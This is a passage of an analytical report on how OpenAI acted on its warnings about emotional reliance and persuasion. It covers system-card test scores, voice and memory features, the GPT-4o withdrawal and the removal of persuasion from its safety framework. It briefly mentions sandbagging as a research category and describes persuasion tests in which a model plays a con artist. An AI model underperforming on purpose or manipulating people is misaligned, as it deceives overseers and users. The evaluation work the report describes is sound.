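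OpenAI also estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company warned that these estimates might change a lot as its methods improved. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, according to Phang and colleagues, and 0.15% of 400 million is 600,000 people.

OpenAI then added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, a commitment it had not made in May. This came 445 days after the warning.

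### What a model-graded score can show

A model-graded score can show whether one version of a chatbot follows a written policy better than another on the same conversations. The grading applies one standard to thousands of replies and is practical to repeat before every release. It can help a developer notice when an update has made a model more likely to encourage emotional reliance, but OpenAI had no such test in April 2025.

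OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so a score of 0.507 does not mean that half of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use encouraged dependence. Hard cases make improvement easier to see, but they also mean that a later model may score well partly because OpenAI has trained it on the known weaknesses of its predecessors.

Any uncertainty in the policy also affects the grader. OpenAI found that clinicians rating the same replies agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, and some of that agreement would occur by chance. An automated grader may be more consistent, but where experts disagree this often, that is partly because it always favors the same view.

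The test's biggest gap is that it grades the model's replies, not their effect on the user, and OpenAI's policy may be wrong about what helps. A reply that recommends seeing friends could comfort one lonely person and make another feel rejected. Someone could also come to depend on a model by talking to it for many hours a day, even if every reply complies with the policy. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi made this objection to OpenAI's later scores, arguing that they measure whether the model broke the policy, when the most important question is whether the response helps or harms the user.

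Finding out whether good results on the release test predict better outcomes would require following people over time. The 2025 trial did this, with questions about loneliness, social contact and dependence, and OpenAI could repeat it with newer models.

### The scores after October 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, 16 days after announcing that emotional reliance would be a standard test. The release included Instant, the faster chat model, and Thinking, which reasons for longer before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both scored lower on the test than the models they replaced.

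The table shows the new model's score from each later card that includes the test for adults, beside the previous model's score from the same card. OpenAI switched to a different test in March 2026.

| Card | Model | Score | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 | 0.986 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.785 | 0.812 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.938 | 0.945 |
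| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.955 | 0.785 |
| March 2026, new test | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.992 | 0.952 |
| March 2026, new test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| April 2026, new test | GPT-5.5 | 0.981 | 0.985 |
| May 2026, new test | GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.963 | 0.995 |
| July 2026, new test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 | 0.915 |

OpenAI called the declines in GPT-5.1 slight, but the Instant model's share of failing replies almost quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%. Early measurements with real users also suggested that this model had got worse, but with low statistical confidence. The Thinking model did worse on the test but clearly better with real users. OpenAI released both models, promised to investigate and said that it would update its safeguards where needed.

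That decision may have been reasonable, since GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August version of GPT-5 and the test uses rare, difficult conversations. But OpenAI had promised in May to block launches over behaviour problems even when other measures looked good. It has not published a minimum score, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-5.1 passed the test or OpenAI overrode a failure.

A month later, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored far better on emotional reliance than its predecessor, while GPT-5.2 Instant, the kind of model most people get for everyday chat, fell from 0.945 to 0.938. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5.2 models had especially improved in this area, but this was true only of the Thinking version.

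OpenAI replaced the test before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant. In the old version, the model answered at the end of a fixed conversation, and the grader checked only that reply. In the new one, described in the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), another model plays the user and reacts to each answer, so the conversation can develop in different ways. This suits a risk that builds up gradually, because a single reply may look harmless even if a long exchange has drawn the user away from other people.

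The new score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with the policy, so it doesn't show how violations are distributed across conversations. If each conversation contained 20 messages from the model, a score of 0.95 could mean that one conversation in twenty violated the policy in every message, or that every conversation included one violation. OpenAI does not report the share of conversations with at least one violation, which would distinguish these cases.

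GPT-5.4's scores are close to the maximum, so OpenAI also tested it on more typical conversations. It took recent exchanges between users and GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), about 10 in 100,000 of the new replies broke the emotional reliance policy, compared with about 16 in 100,000 for the older model. On the simulated conversations, which represent the hardest cases, the new model's rate was 1,500 in 100,000.

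Scores fell again in the spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.981 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), just below GPT-5.4. The Instant version's score fell further, from 0.995 to 0.963, so the share of failing messages rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes this fall as not statistically significant and reports no observed increase in undesirable responses among real users. It does not give the number of test conversations, so readers cannot check the claim about significance or tell how large a decline the test could detect.

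Small differences between models' scores mean little, because OpenAI's figures for the same model also change. The 15 August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 in the October addendum and 0.688 in the November card. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.952 on the new test in March and 0.992 in May.

The July score for GPT-5.5 changed the most in the other direction, falling from 0.981 in the model's own card to 0.915 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so the failure rate more than quadrupled. Its score for conversations about mental health fell from 0.981 to 0.820. The scores for the three older models in the table did not change. Either GPT-5.5 got worse after its release, or OpenAI altered the test and reran it only on the newer models. OpenAI gives its usual caution about scores for older models, but tells readers to expect only slight differences.

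GPT-5.6's most capable version, Sol, scored 0.953, which is better than GPT-5.5's score from July but worse than the one from April. The two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, scored 0.976 and 0.957. These scores don't help compare OpenAI with Anthropic or Google, because OpenAI grades replies against its own policy and builds its difficult cases from its own users' conversations.

Emotional reliance was still part of OpenAI's testing in September 2026, when the company released GPT-6 Astra. It was one of six risks that OpenAI tested specifically for users under 18, and Astra did better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. For users of all ages, its stated aim is a model that does not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships. The under-18 scores measure something different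 from the adult scores because they include the extra protections that teenagers get, whereas OpenAI runs its main safety tests on the model without the product's other safeguards.

OpenAI reported emotional reliance scores from October 2025 to September 2026 but never named a passing score or mentioned a release that the test had delayed. It may have retrained a model privately after a bad result, but the cards show that it released several models whose scores had declined. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 Instant, the company promised to keep investigating or monitoring. It did not comment on the smaller declines in GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.5. OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance before release, but there is no public evidence that the test has blocked one.

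### What the warning contributed

Under the classification used earlier, the August 2024 disclosure was at first an unchanged launch. A later safeguard followed on 3 October 2025, when OpenAI updated the default model, and a changed rule followed on 27 October. The warning probably explains the research that preceded the test and some of the test's design, but it explains the test's timing much less well.

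The link between the warning and the research is strong. OpenAI had promised a study and carried one out within months, and the researchers used data from the testing described in the card. OpenAI also wrote that its October definitions of emotional reliance built on its earlier work. It might have done the same research without publishing a warning, since its staff had access to the testers' remarks either way. But the warning made the promise public, so outsiders could ask whether OpenAI had kept it.

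Some delay was reasonable, because in August 2024 OpenAI had only a few remarks from testers and no agreed way to measure the risk. It needed to find out how often people became attached to ChatGPT and which behaviour to discourage. This explains the delay up to early 2025 better than the delay after it. By May, the company had finished the study and admitted that this work was missing from its release process, but it still hadn't added it when it launched GPT-5 in August. The retrospective score of 0.507 suggests that a test at launch would have found a serious weakness.

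OpenAI's explanation in May was that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been "a primary focus". Use may well have grown that much, but the company had published its own warning about emotional bonds nine months before that explanation, so it chose its priorities with some knowledge of the risk.

Users had a more visible effect on the release process. Their feedback on the April update helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw it within days, and the same week OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems. However, users were reacting to flattery, so OpenAI's first new release tests were for sycophancy, and tests for emotional reliance followed almost six months later.

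A lawsuit may have affected the timing. In late August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. About a week later, the company published its 120-day plan, in which it said the work was already under way. The GPT-5 card, published before the lawsuit, supports this because OpenAI mentioned its work on new benchmarks there. It would also have been hard to consult more than 170 clinicians and retrain a model in the roughly five weeks between the lawsuit and the October update. The lawsuit therefore probably did not start the work, but it gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish quickly and publish the results.

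## Humanlike voice, memory and personality after the warning

OpenAI's test for emotional reliance grades ChatGPT's replies, but the 2024 warning also concerned ChatGPT's humanlike voice and memory. Over the next two years OpenAI made the voice more humanlike, expanded the memory and let users choose a warmer personality. It eventually added safeguards against emotional reliance to the voice, but the only safeguards specific to memory and personality were some controls for parents.

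### Voice

On 24 September 2024, 47 days after the warning, OpenAI began rolling out Advanced Voice Mode to all Plus and Team subscribers. Users could choose from nine voices, with descriptions such as "animated and earnest", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*. OpenAI also gave the voice assistant a memory, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI finally brings humanlike ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*, so the release combined the two features in the warning. The launch was unchanged with regard to emotional reliance, since OpenAI had not yet begun gathering data for the study it had promised and none of its documented voice safeguards addressed attachment.

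By August 2025 everyone had access to Advanced Voice, and free users could talk for hours a day instead of minutes. OpenAI planned to retire the older Standard Voice, which read out written answers, on 9 September. Many users objected, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode* reported that they preferred its "calm, grounded, and safe" sound. On 9 September, OpenAI said it would keep Standard Voice while it worked on their complaints. These users were attached to the less humanlike of the two voices. OpenAI's study had also found slightly more emotional cues in conversations with the older voice, so a realistic voice cannot be the only cause of attachment.

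The biggest change came on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-Live, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time. It waits through pauses and says "mhmm" while the user talks. *Introducing GPT-Live* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, including by dictation.

This time OpenAI tested the voice for emotional reliance before release. It took recordings from users who had agreed to share them and chose cases that the previous voice models had handled poorly. OpenAI reported these scores, where higher is better:

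| Category | Advanced Voice | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both new models scored lowest on emotional reliance, the only category in which GPT-Live-1 did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the drop as slight and not statistically significant. On a second test, which used artificial recordings, the new models did at least as well as the old ones in every category. In the launch announcement, OpenAI said only that GPT-Live matched or beat the old voice in "nearly all" areas, without naming emotional reliance as an exception.

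Early red-teaming led OpenAI to focus its safety work on emotional reliance, sexual content and self-harm, and it concluded from later rounds that the fixes were robust. The system can steer or interrupt an unsafe reply and, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI also promised to monitor emotional reliance after launch, building on its earlier research into emotional use. It did not mention the GPT-4o warning that preceded that research, but these measures closely match the risk it described and count as a later safeguard.

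Time limits do little to protect the heaviest users, who showed the most signs of dependence in the 2025 studies. Since September 2026, OpenAI has limited Plus subscribers to three hours of GPT-Live-1 a day. Those on the $100 Pro plan get 15 hours, and those on the $200 plan have no limit.

### Memory

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record a steady expansion of memory:

- **October 2025:** ChatGPT begins deciding which saved memories to prioritise, based partly on how often the user talks about a topic.
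- **January 2026:** it gets better at finding details in past chats, for Plus and Pro subscribers.
- **May 2026:** it can draw more on past chats, files and a connected Gmail account.
- **June 2026:** it starts updating memories automatically, and paying users get twice the capacity.

Users can see some of the information behind a personalised reply, correct or delete it, turn memory off, or open a temporary chat. These controls help more with privacy and outdated information than with attachment, because someone who values being remembered has little reason to turn memory off.

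The safeguard that best matches the warning is a set of parental controls for teenagers' accounts. Since 29 September 2025, parents have been able to turn off voice and memory and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, but only if they and their teenager agree to link accounts. OpenAI presented the controls as a way for families to guide their use of ChatGPT and didn't mention attachment.

The GPT-4o warning does not appear in any of the notes on voice, memory or personality from late August 2025 to October 2026. The notes are short announcements for customers, so the omission is weak evidence about what OpenAI's staff considered. But a user who read there about a new memory feature would not have learned that the company had once linked memory to dependence.

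### Personality and romantic conversation

In November 2025, OpenAI offered a revised set of personalities for ChatGPT, including Friendly, Professional, Candid and Quirky. In December it added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Users can turn these up or down, so the controls could help someone who finds the chatbot too intimate. But people who are attached to it seem more likely to choose extra warmth.

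The default personality changed too. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, as warmer and more conversational. Its share of failing replies on the emotional reliance test was almost four times that of the earlier model. The warmer tone may not have caused the decline, since many other things changed between the two models, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of tone.

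Sexual conversation has had more safeguards than emotional attachment from the start. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users ‘emotionally attached’* noted the problem of requests for erotic speech, which OpenAI filtered before it opened GPT-4o's voice to more users. In January 2026 the company began estimating which accounts belong to people under 18 to apply its protections for teenagers, which it later extended to romantic roleplay. For adults, it aims to avoid encouraging dependence, an aim that does not rule out romance. A test for sexual content cannot show whether OpenAI meets that aim, since a conversation can foster dependence without being sexual.

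### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It wanted to simplify the choice of models for about 700 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025).

Users protested within hours, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, while free users had to stay with GPT-5. The company did not commit to keeping the model permanently, and BTW Media's *GPT-4o returns after GPT-5 backlash but with conditions* reported that its future depended on demand. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described a "series of apologies" and compared the reaction to a funeral that enthusiasts had recently held for Claude 3, an Anthropic model.

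Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the failure to keep offering GPT-4o "a miss" and said he was surprised by the "level of attachment" to it. But OpenAI had reason to expect some distress, given the 2024 warning and its own 2025 survey, in which changes to the model distressed heavy users slightly more than others. The company may have underestimated how many people were attached to the model or how strongly.

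Turley promised notice before future removals, and OpenAI said it would bring some of GPT-4o's "warmth" to GPT-5. The protest therefore led OpenAI to restore, and try to reproduce, a quality it had reason to treat carefully, given its own earlier warning.

The final retirement came six months later, on 13 February 2026, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. It had announced the change on 29 January. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. The release note referred readers to a separate blog post for the reasons. In May, when OpenAI announced the retirement of two more models, it said it was "continuing to retire older models with limited usage" to serve its newer ones better. By June it had a general rule that models stay in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor comes out.

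Neither removal counts as a follow-up to the warning, although both withdrew the model the warning was about. OpenAI cited simplicity in August and usage later. The 90-day rule is a change, but it responds to the protest and covers how a model is withdrawn, not how users become attached to it.

### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied a sample of 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read them all, developed ten categories and marked which applied to each post.

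About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. These figures include the 6% that did both. Some users had named their companion and believed it existed only in this model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others had built working routines around GPT-4o and found GPT-5 less creative or less reliable.

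Lai then used keyword lists to examine how users wrote about losing the choice of model. Of the posts that mentioned this loss, 27.7% also used language about rights, such as consent or having a say, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 such posts. Language about grief and friendship was not significantly more common in posts that mentioned losing the choice.

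Lai concludes that taking away the choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. The data fit that explanation but support it only weakly. Someone who complains that a company forced a change on them is already close to making a claim about rights, so the study's definitions may account for some of the link between the two. The keyword lists also missed many relevant posts.

The study shows what a vocal group felt, but not how common those feelings were. The posts came from 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief or anger in public. Nearly 59% of the posts fitted none of the ten categories. Even so, the study gives two separate reasons to handle a withdrawal carefully. Some people need a dependable work tool and others have lost a companion, so a company could satisfy the first group and still hurt the second.

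### How a withdrawal can cause harm

Removing a risky product usually protects its users, but when the risk is emotional reliance, the people most at risk are also those who will miss the product most. They may have confided in the chatbot for months and come to rely on it when they are anxious or lonely. If the company suddenly withdraws it, they lose that support and may have nobody else to turn to.

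This had happened before with smaller companion apps. Lai summarises a study of the closure of one called Soulmate, whose users described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others grieved for one they thought they could not get back. Another companion app, Replika, stayed open when it removed erotic roleplay in 2023, but users still reacted as if their companion had died.

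The Replika case suggests that when a company retrains a model to be less intimate as a safeguard, users attached to the old version can feel that it has been taken away, even if the product keeps its name. If a company waits to act on a warning, the remedy may do more harm because more people have become attached in the meantime. The company may also face more protest, as OpenAI did.

Lai suggests easing the loss with measures such as archives, optional access to older models, or a way to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. Each has drawbacks. Access to the old model gives people time to adjust but prolongs their dependence, and carrying the relationship over could make that dependence permanent. Advance notice avoids both problems, though it may not be enough for someone in crisis.

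The distress in the #Keep4o posts is not a reason to keep a harmful companion running forever. The posts cover nine days, so they don't show whether the distress lasted or whether some users were better off months later.

### Measuring humanlike behaviour

Companies could also act earlier, by measuring how humanlike a model is before people become attached to it. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, introduces a test for this called AnthroBench. The test covers 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of feelings or other inner states, and attempts to build a relationship with the user.

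They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and a version of GPT-4o dated two days before OpenAI's warning. The test worked as follows:

1. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as one about the model's favourite childhood activity.
2. They adapted each question to eight situations covering friendship, life coaching, career advice and everyday planning, which gave 960 openings.
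3. Another copy of Gemini played the user and continued each conversation until the tested model had replied five times.
4. Three judge models, one each from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, checked the replies for 13 of the behaviours. A behaviour counted if at least two judges found it. The researchers measured the remaining one, the use of words such as "I", with a simple count.

The four models behaved similarly. Relationship-building was the most common type of behaviour, and all four validated the user's feelings or views in more than half of their messages. Humanlike behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test that grades only one reply would miss much of this behaviour.

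Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether these behaviours affect people by having 1,101 adults talk to one of two versions of Gemini for 10 to 20 minutes. Those who used the more humanlike version rated it 4 out of 5 for human likeness on average, compared with 3.25 for the other version. They were also more likely to describe it in terms that suit a person.

The AnthroBench results suggest that humanlike behaviour was common across the industry in 2024 and that GPT-4o did not stand out in text. This makes it harder to blame users' attachment to GPT-4o on its wording alone. ChatGPT's large number of users, its memory and its voice may all have contributed, and OpenAI updated the model several times before the protest. AnthroBench covers only short text conversations with a simulated user, so it cannot test what OpenAI said about voice or long-term use. It also measures whether people see a model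 as humanlike, not whether they come to depend on it.

Scores also depend on what researchers count as humanlike. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such behaviours in answers from OpenAI's models. Their examples include routine apologies and a statement by ChatGPT that it has no personal name "like a human". Removing all 17 would make a product stranger and less polite, but not necessarily safer.

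### The arguments over warm design

A warm, humanlike chatbot can be easier to use, especially for children, older people and people with disabilities. Karami and colleagues add that it may comfort and motivate people, help them keep good habits and make them more willing to follow instructions in education or healthcare. Some #Keep4o users credited GPT-4o with relieving their anxiety or depression. In the 2025 trial, voice users had better wellbeing than text users with the same amount of use.

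In OpenAI's tests, people strongly preferred GPT-Live to the older voice after conversations of five to ten minutes. That is a good reason to offer it, but such short trials cannot reveal a dependence that takes weeks to develop.

However, a humanlike manner can lead people to trust a model's mistakes, share private information or let a company influence what they buy and believe. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) list 21 such concerns in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, but do not estimate how often each harm occurs. They also argue that people may respond to a chatbot as if it had a mind even when they know it is a machine. If so, reminding users that they are talking to an AI is a weak safeguard.

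A company can drop some humanlike behaviour, such as inventing a childhood or claiming to have a body, without losing much. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that developers already train their models to avoid this. Empathy and validation are harder to give up because they can help someone through a bad evening, even though they can also give that person a reason to rely on the chatbot the next day. How much warmth is too much probably depends on the user and on how long the relationship lasts. Companies could study this by assigning people different levels of warmth and following them for several months.

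## How persuasion was rated and then dropped from OpenAI's framework

OpenAI had tests, thresholds and a published rating for persuasion in the GPT-4o card, but removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025. After that, a model's persuasive ability could no longer hold back a release under the framework, though the company kept its rules against political manipulation and continued to look for misuse. By contrast, emotional reliance started as a warning and gained a release test in October 2025.

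### What a medium rating meant

OpenAI (2023) defined its four levels of persuasion by comparison with human persuaders:

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or to a conversation with a randomly chosen person |
| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" |
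| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI based the scale on the reasoning that strongly persuasive content usually takes people a lot of effort to produce, but a model can produce any content up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost. It expected a model rated medium to significantly help biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams. It compared the possible effect on politics and marketing to that of hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

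That is a serious effect, yet OpenAI's rules allowed it to release any model rated medium or below, so a model that fitted this description could launch with no new safeguard. A model's persuasion rating would rise above medium only if the model could "dramatically affect elections". This left a very wide range between the ability to write a competent op-ed and the persuasiveness of someone who can change a whole country. The framework included neither an example of such a person nor a test score to mark the boundary.

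### The GPT-4o tests

OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's text and voice separately. For text, it measured how much articles and chatbots produced with the model changed people's opinions on selected political topics, compared with articles by professional human writers. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall but did better in three of the twelve comparisons. Under the thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, this result put text just above the threshold for medium risk.

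The AI versions might win a few of twelve comparisons by luck, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4o could outdo professionals on any particular topic. It is better evidence that the model's writing was in the same range as typical human writing, which is what a medium rating meant.

OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice as low. Its voice study had more than 3,800 participants and measured changes in their hypothetical party preferences. OpenAI recruited only in US states where three election forecasters all considered the Senate race safe, presumably to avoid influencing a close contest. Participants either listened to a recorded clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. The AI clips were 78% as effective as the human clips, and the AI conversations were 65% as effective as the human ones.

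The effects had almost disappeared when the company surveyed participants again a week later. It reported effects of 0.8% for the AI conversations and -0.72% for the AI clips. The company debriefed participants by playing them clips from the opposing side, but only after this second survey, so the debriefing cannot explain why the effects faded.

These results are reassuring about a single exchange with GPT-4o, but they are less informative about a campaign, which can reach the same voter many times. The percentages also compare one AI speaker with one human speaker. A campaign can afford a limited number of human callers, while a model can talk to many people at once, so 65% of the human effect per conversation could still add up to a larger total effect. OpenAI gave this reason for tracking persuasion.

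Some red teamers also worried that false information might be more convincing in an emotive voice. OpenAI responded by citing the persuasion ratings. But the voice study measured party preference, so it did not directly test whether a voice makes a false claim easier to believe.

### The ratings in early 2025

OpenAI rated persuasion medium in several later cards, including three from early 2025. In January, it published the *o3-mini System Card*, on a small reasoning model. In February, it published the *Deep research System Card*, on a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and writes long reports, and the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, on a large chat model.

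By then OpenAI had moved from opinion surveys to quicker tests:

| Test | What happens | Results |
|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | Models reply to posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds; human raters score these and real replies from 1 to 5 | GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and deep research all in the 80th–90th percentile of human replies |
| Side-by-side messages | People choose the more persuasive of two models' short political posts | o1 preferred to GPT-4o 53.3% of the time |
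| MakeMePay | The model plays a con artist and asks for money from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100 | GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of games, deep research in 36% |
| MakeMeSay | The model tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword without noticing | GPT-4.5 succeeded in 72% of games, deep research in 24% |

The ChangeMyView result means that raters would find a random AI reply more persuasive than a random human one about 80–90% of the time. OpenAI associated clearly superhuman performance with scores well above the 95th percentile, which no model reached. However, the raters were judging arguments addressed to somebody else, so the test measured how persuasive a reply looked rather than whether it changed anyone's mind. The test also hardly distinguished between the models, since they all scored in the same range.

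A more basic problem is that both games test persuasion on another AI model. GPT-4.5 often got paid because it asked for very little, such as $2 or $3 out of the $100, though deep research took more money in total. Asking for small amounts may work on people too, but GPT-4.5's score could equally reflect a weakness of GPT-4o.

These tests all measure single messages or short exchanges, so none of them could have shown that a model had become a country-wide change agent. In both February cards, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world risk also depends on how content is personalised, distributed at scale and presented to people over time. The influence operations it had detected on its own platform often involved "repeated exposure or emotional reliance".

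In the deep research card, OpenAI added that the model was slow, expensive to run and subject to low usage limits, so anyone planning a mass campaign would probably choose something cheaper and faster. This was a sensible point about the product as it stood in February, but it was not a finding about the model's ability, and speed and usage limits can change after a card comes out.

### What OpenAI did at medium

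Although a medium rating required no safeguards, OpenAI added some. With deep research, it introduced a new refusal behaviour for political persuasion tasks. For GPT-4.5, it listed safety training on such tasks, monitoring for persuasion risks, and investigations of suspected influence operations and improper political activity. Under this report's classification, these count as safeguards before release.

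How well they worked is less clear. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on a set of deliberately difficult jailbreaks that covered political persuasion, illicit advice, extremism, hate crimes and self-harm. The model gave a safe answer 51% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 63% for o1. OpenAI gave only a combined score, so readers cannot tell how many of the failures involved political persuasion.

OpenAI did not at first offer deep research through its API, and the system card originally suggested that this was connected to its work on persuasion. OpenAI later edited the card. According to a correction to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*, the company said that the wording was incorrect and that its persuasion work was separate from the API decision.

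Only the first version suggested that the persuasion risk had led OpenAI to restrict the release, though OpenAI's correction may be accurate. The restriction was later lifted in either case. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports that developers got deep research versions of o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had revised its framework just before it released o3, so persuasion was no longer a tracked category by then.

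### The removal in April 2025

OpenAI published the revised framework on 15 April 2025. From then on, it would track an ability only if the resulting risk met five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for the ability to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
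- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

Biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met the criteria. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criterion they failed. It added that many of the challenges needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

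OpenAI may have dropped persuasion because its harms don't fit the company's definition of severe harm, which counts only casualties and financial losses. A manipulated election can do enormous damage to a democracy without killing anyone or causing a loss measurable in dollars. But OpenAI used almost the same definition of catastrophic risk in 2023, when it included persuasion, so the definition alone can't explain the change.

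OpenAI may also have dropped persuasion because it was hard to measure, since the company had said two months earlier that it was rethinking its tests. But the framework does cover abilities that are hard to measure. Its second list, called research categories, is for possible sources of severe harm that need more study before they can meet the criteria. The list includes nuclear and radiological risks and models that deliberately underperform in tests, but not persuasion.

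### What replaced the rating

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three ways the company will handle persuasion. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, rules out using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates misuse, including influence operations. In the framework itself, the company mentions its continued research on persuasion, its work on a technical standard for labelling where content comes from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

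Most of the measures OpenAI cited when it dropped persuasion from its framework already existed. OpenAI had listed both the political safety training and the investigations in its February system cards, and the version of the Model Spec it cited also dated from February. The revision mainly removed a pre-release test with a threshold that could stop a launch, which made the rules looser.

Unlike a threshold, the remaining measures apply to what customers do with a model, however persuasive it is. A rule against campaigning can stop a political consultant who uses ChatGPT openly, and OpenAI can close an account when it finds a breach. The rule is much less effective against people who hide their purpose, because a request for a moving speech about immigration looks the same whether it comes from a student or a campaign. Investigators also learn about an operation only after it has started.

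The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the country's first national elections under this arrangement. To judge how well the rules worked, an outsider would need to know how many campaign requests the models refused, how many accounts OpenAI closed, and how much prohibited political material the models still produced. OpenAI could count the first two, but nobody can reliably count the third. In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results only for tracked categories, so it has not committed there to releasing any of these figures for persuasion. Without them, enforcement in those elections should be classified as "cannot be determined".

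The ratings in later cards follow the new list. In July 2026, OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 models under the framework for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and self-improvement, but not persuasion. Readers therefore can't compare persuasion ratings for GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.5, as they could for GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o.

The emotional reliance test covers a small part of the gap. OpenAI had observed that influence operations often exploit emotional reliance, so a model that discourages dependence should be less useful to them. But a model could pass the test and still write very effective propaganda.

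### The arguments over the removal

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported reactions the day after the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, called the downgrade a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power" of language models. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments.

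Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems seemed to be getting closer to it. The ratings offer limited support for this concern. The persuasion rating for text rose from borderline medium in August 2024 to medium in early 2025, but the tests changed in between.

The most detailed objection came from thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought only the last criterion, on instantaneous or irremediable harms, could exclude persuasion, and he argued that excluding it on that ground was a mistake. People can normally correct a harm once they notice it, but a sufficiently persuasive model may convince them that nothing is wrong, so they will not try. He accepted that society and other teams at OpenAI could deal with persuasion at the medium level, but thought they could not deal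 with it at the critical level.

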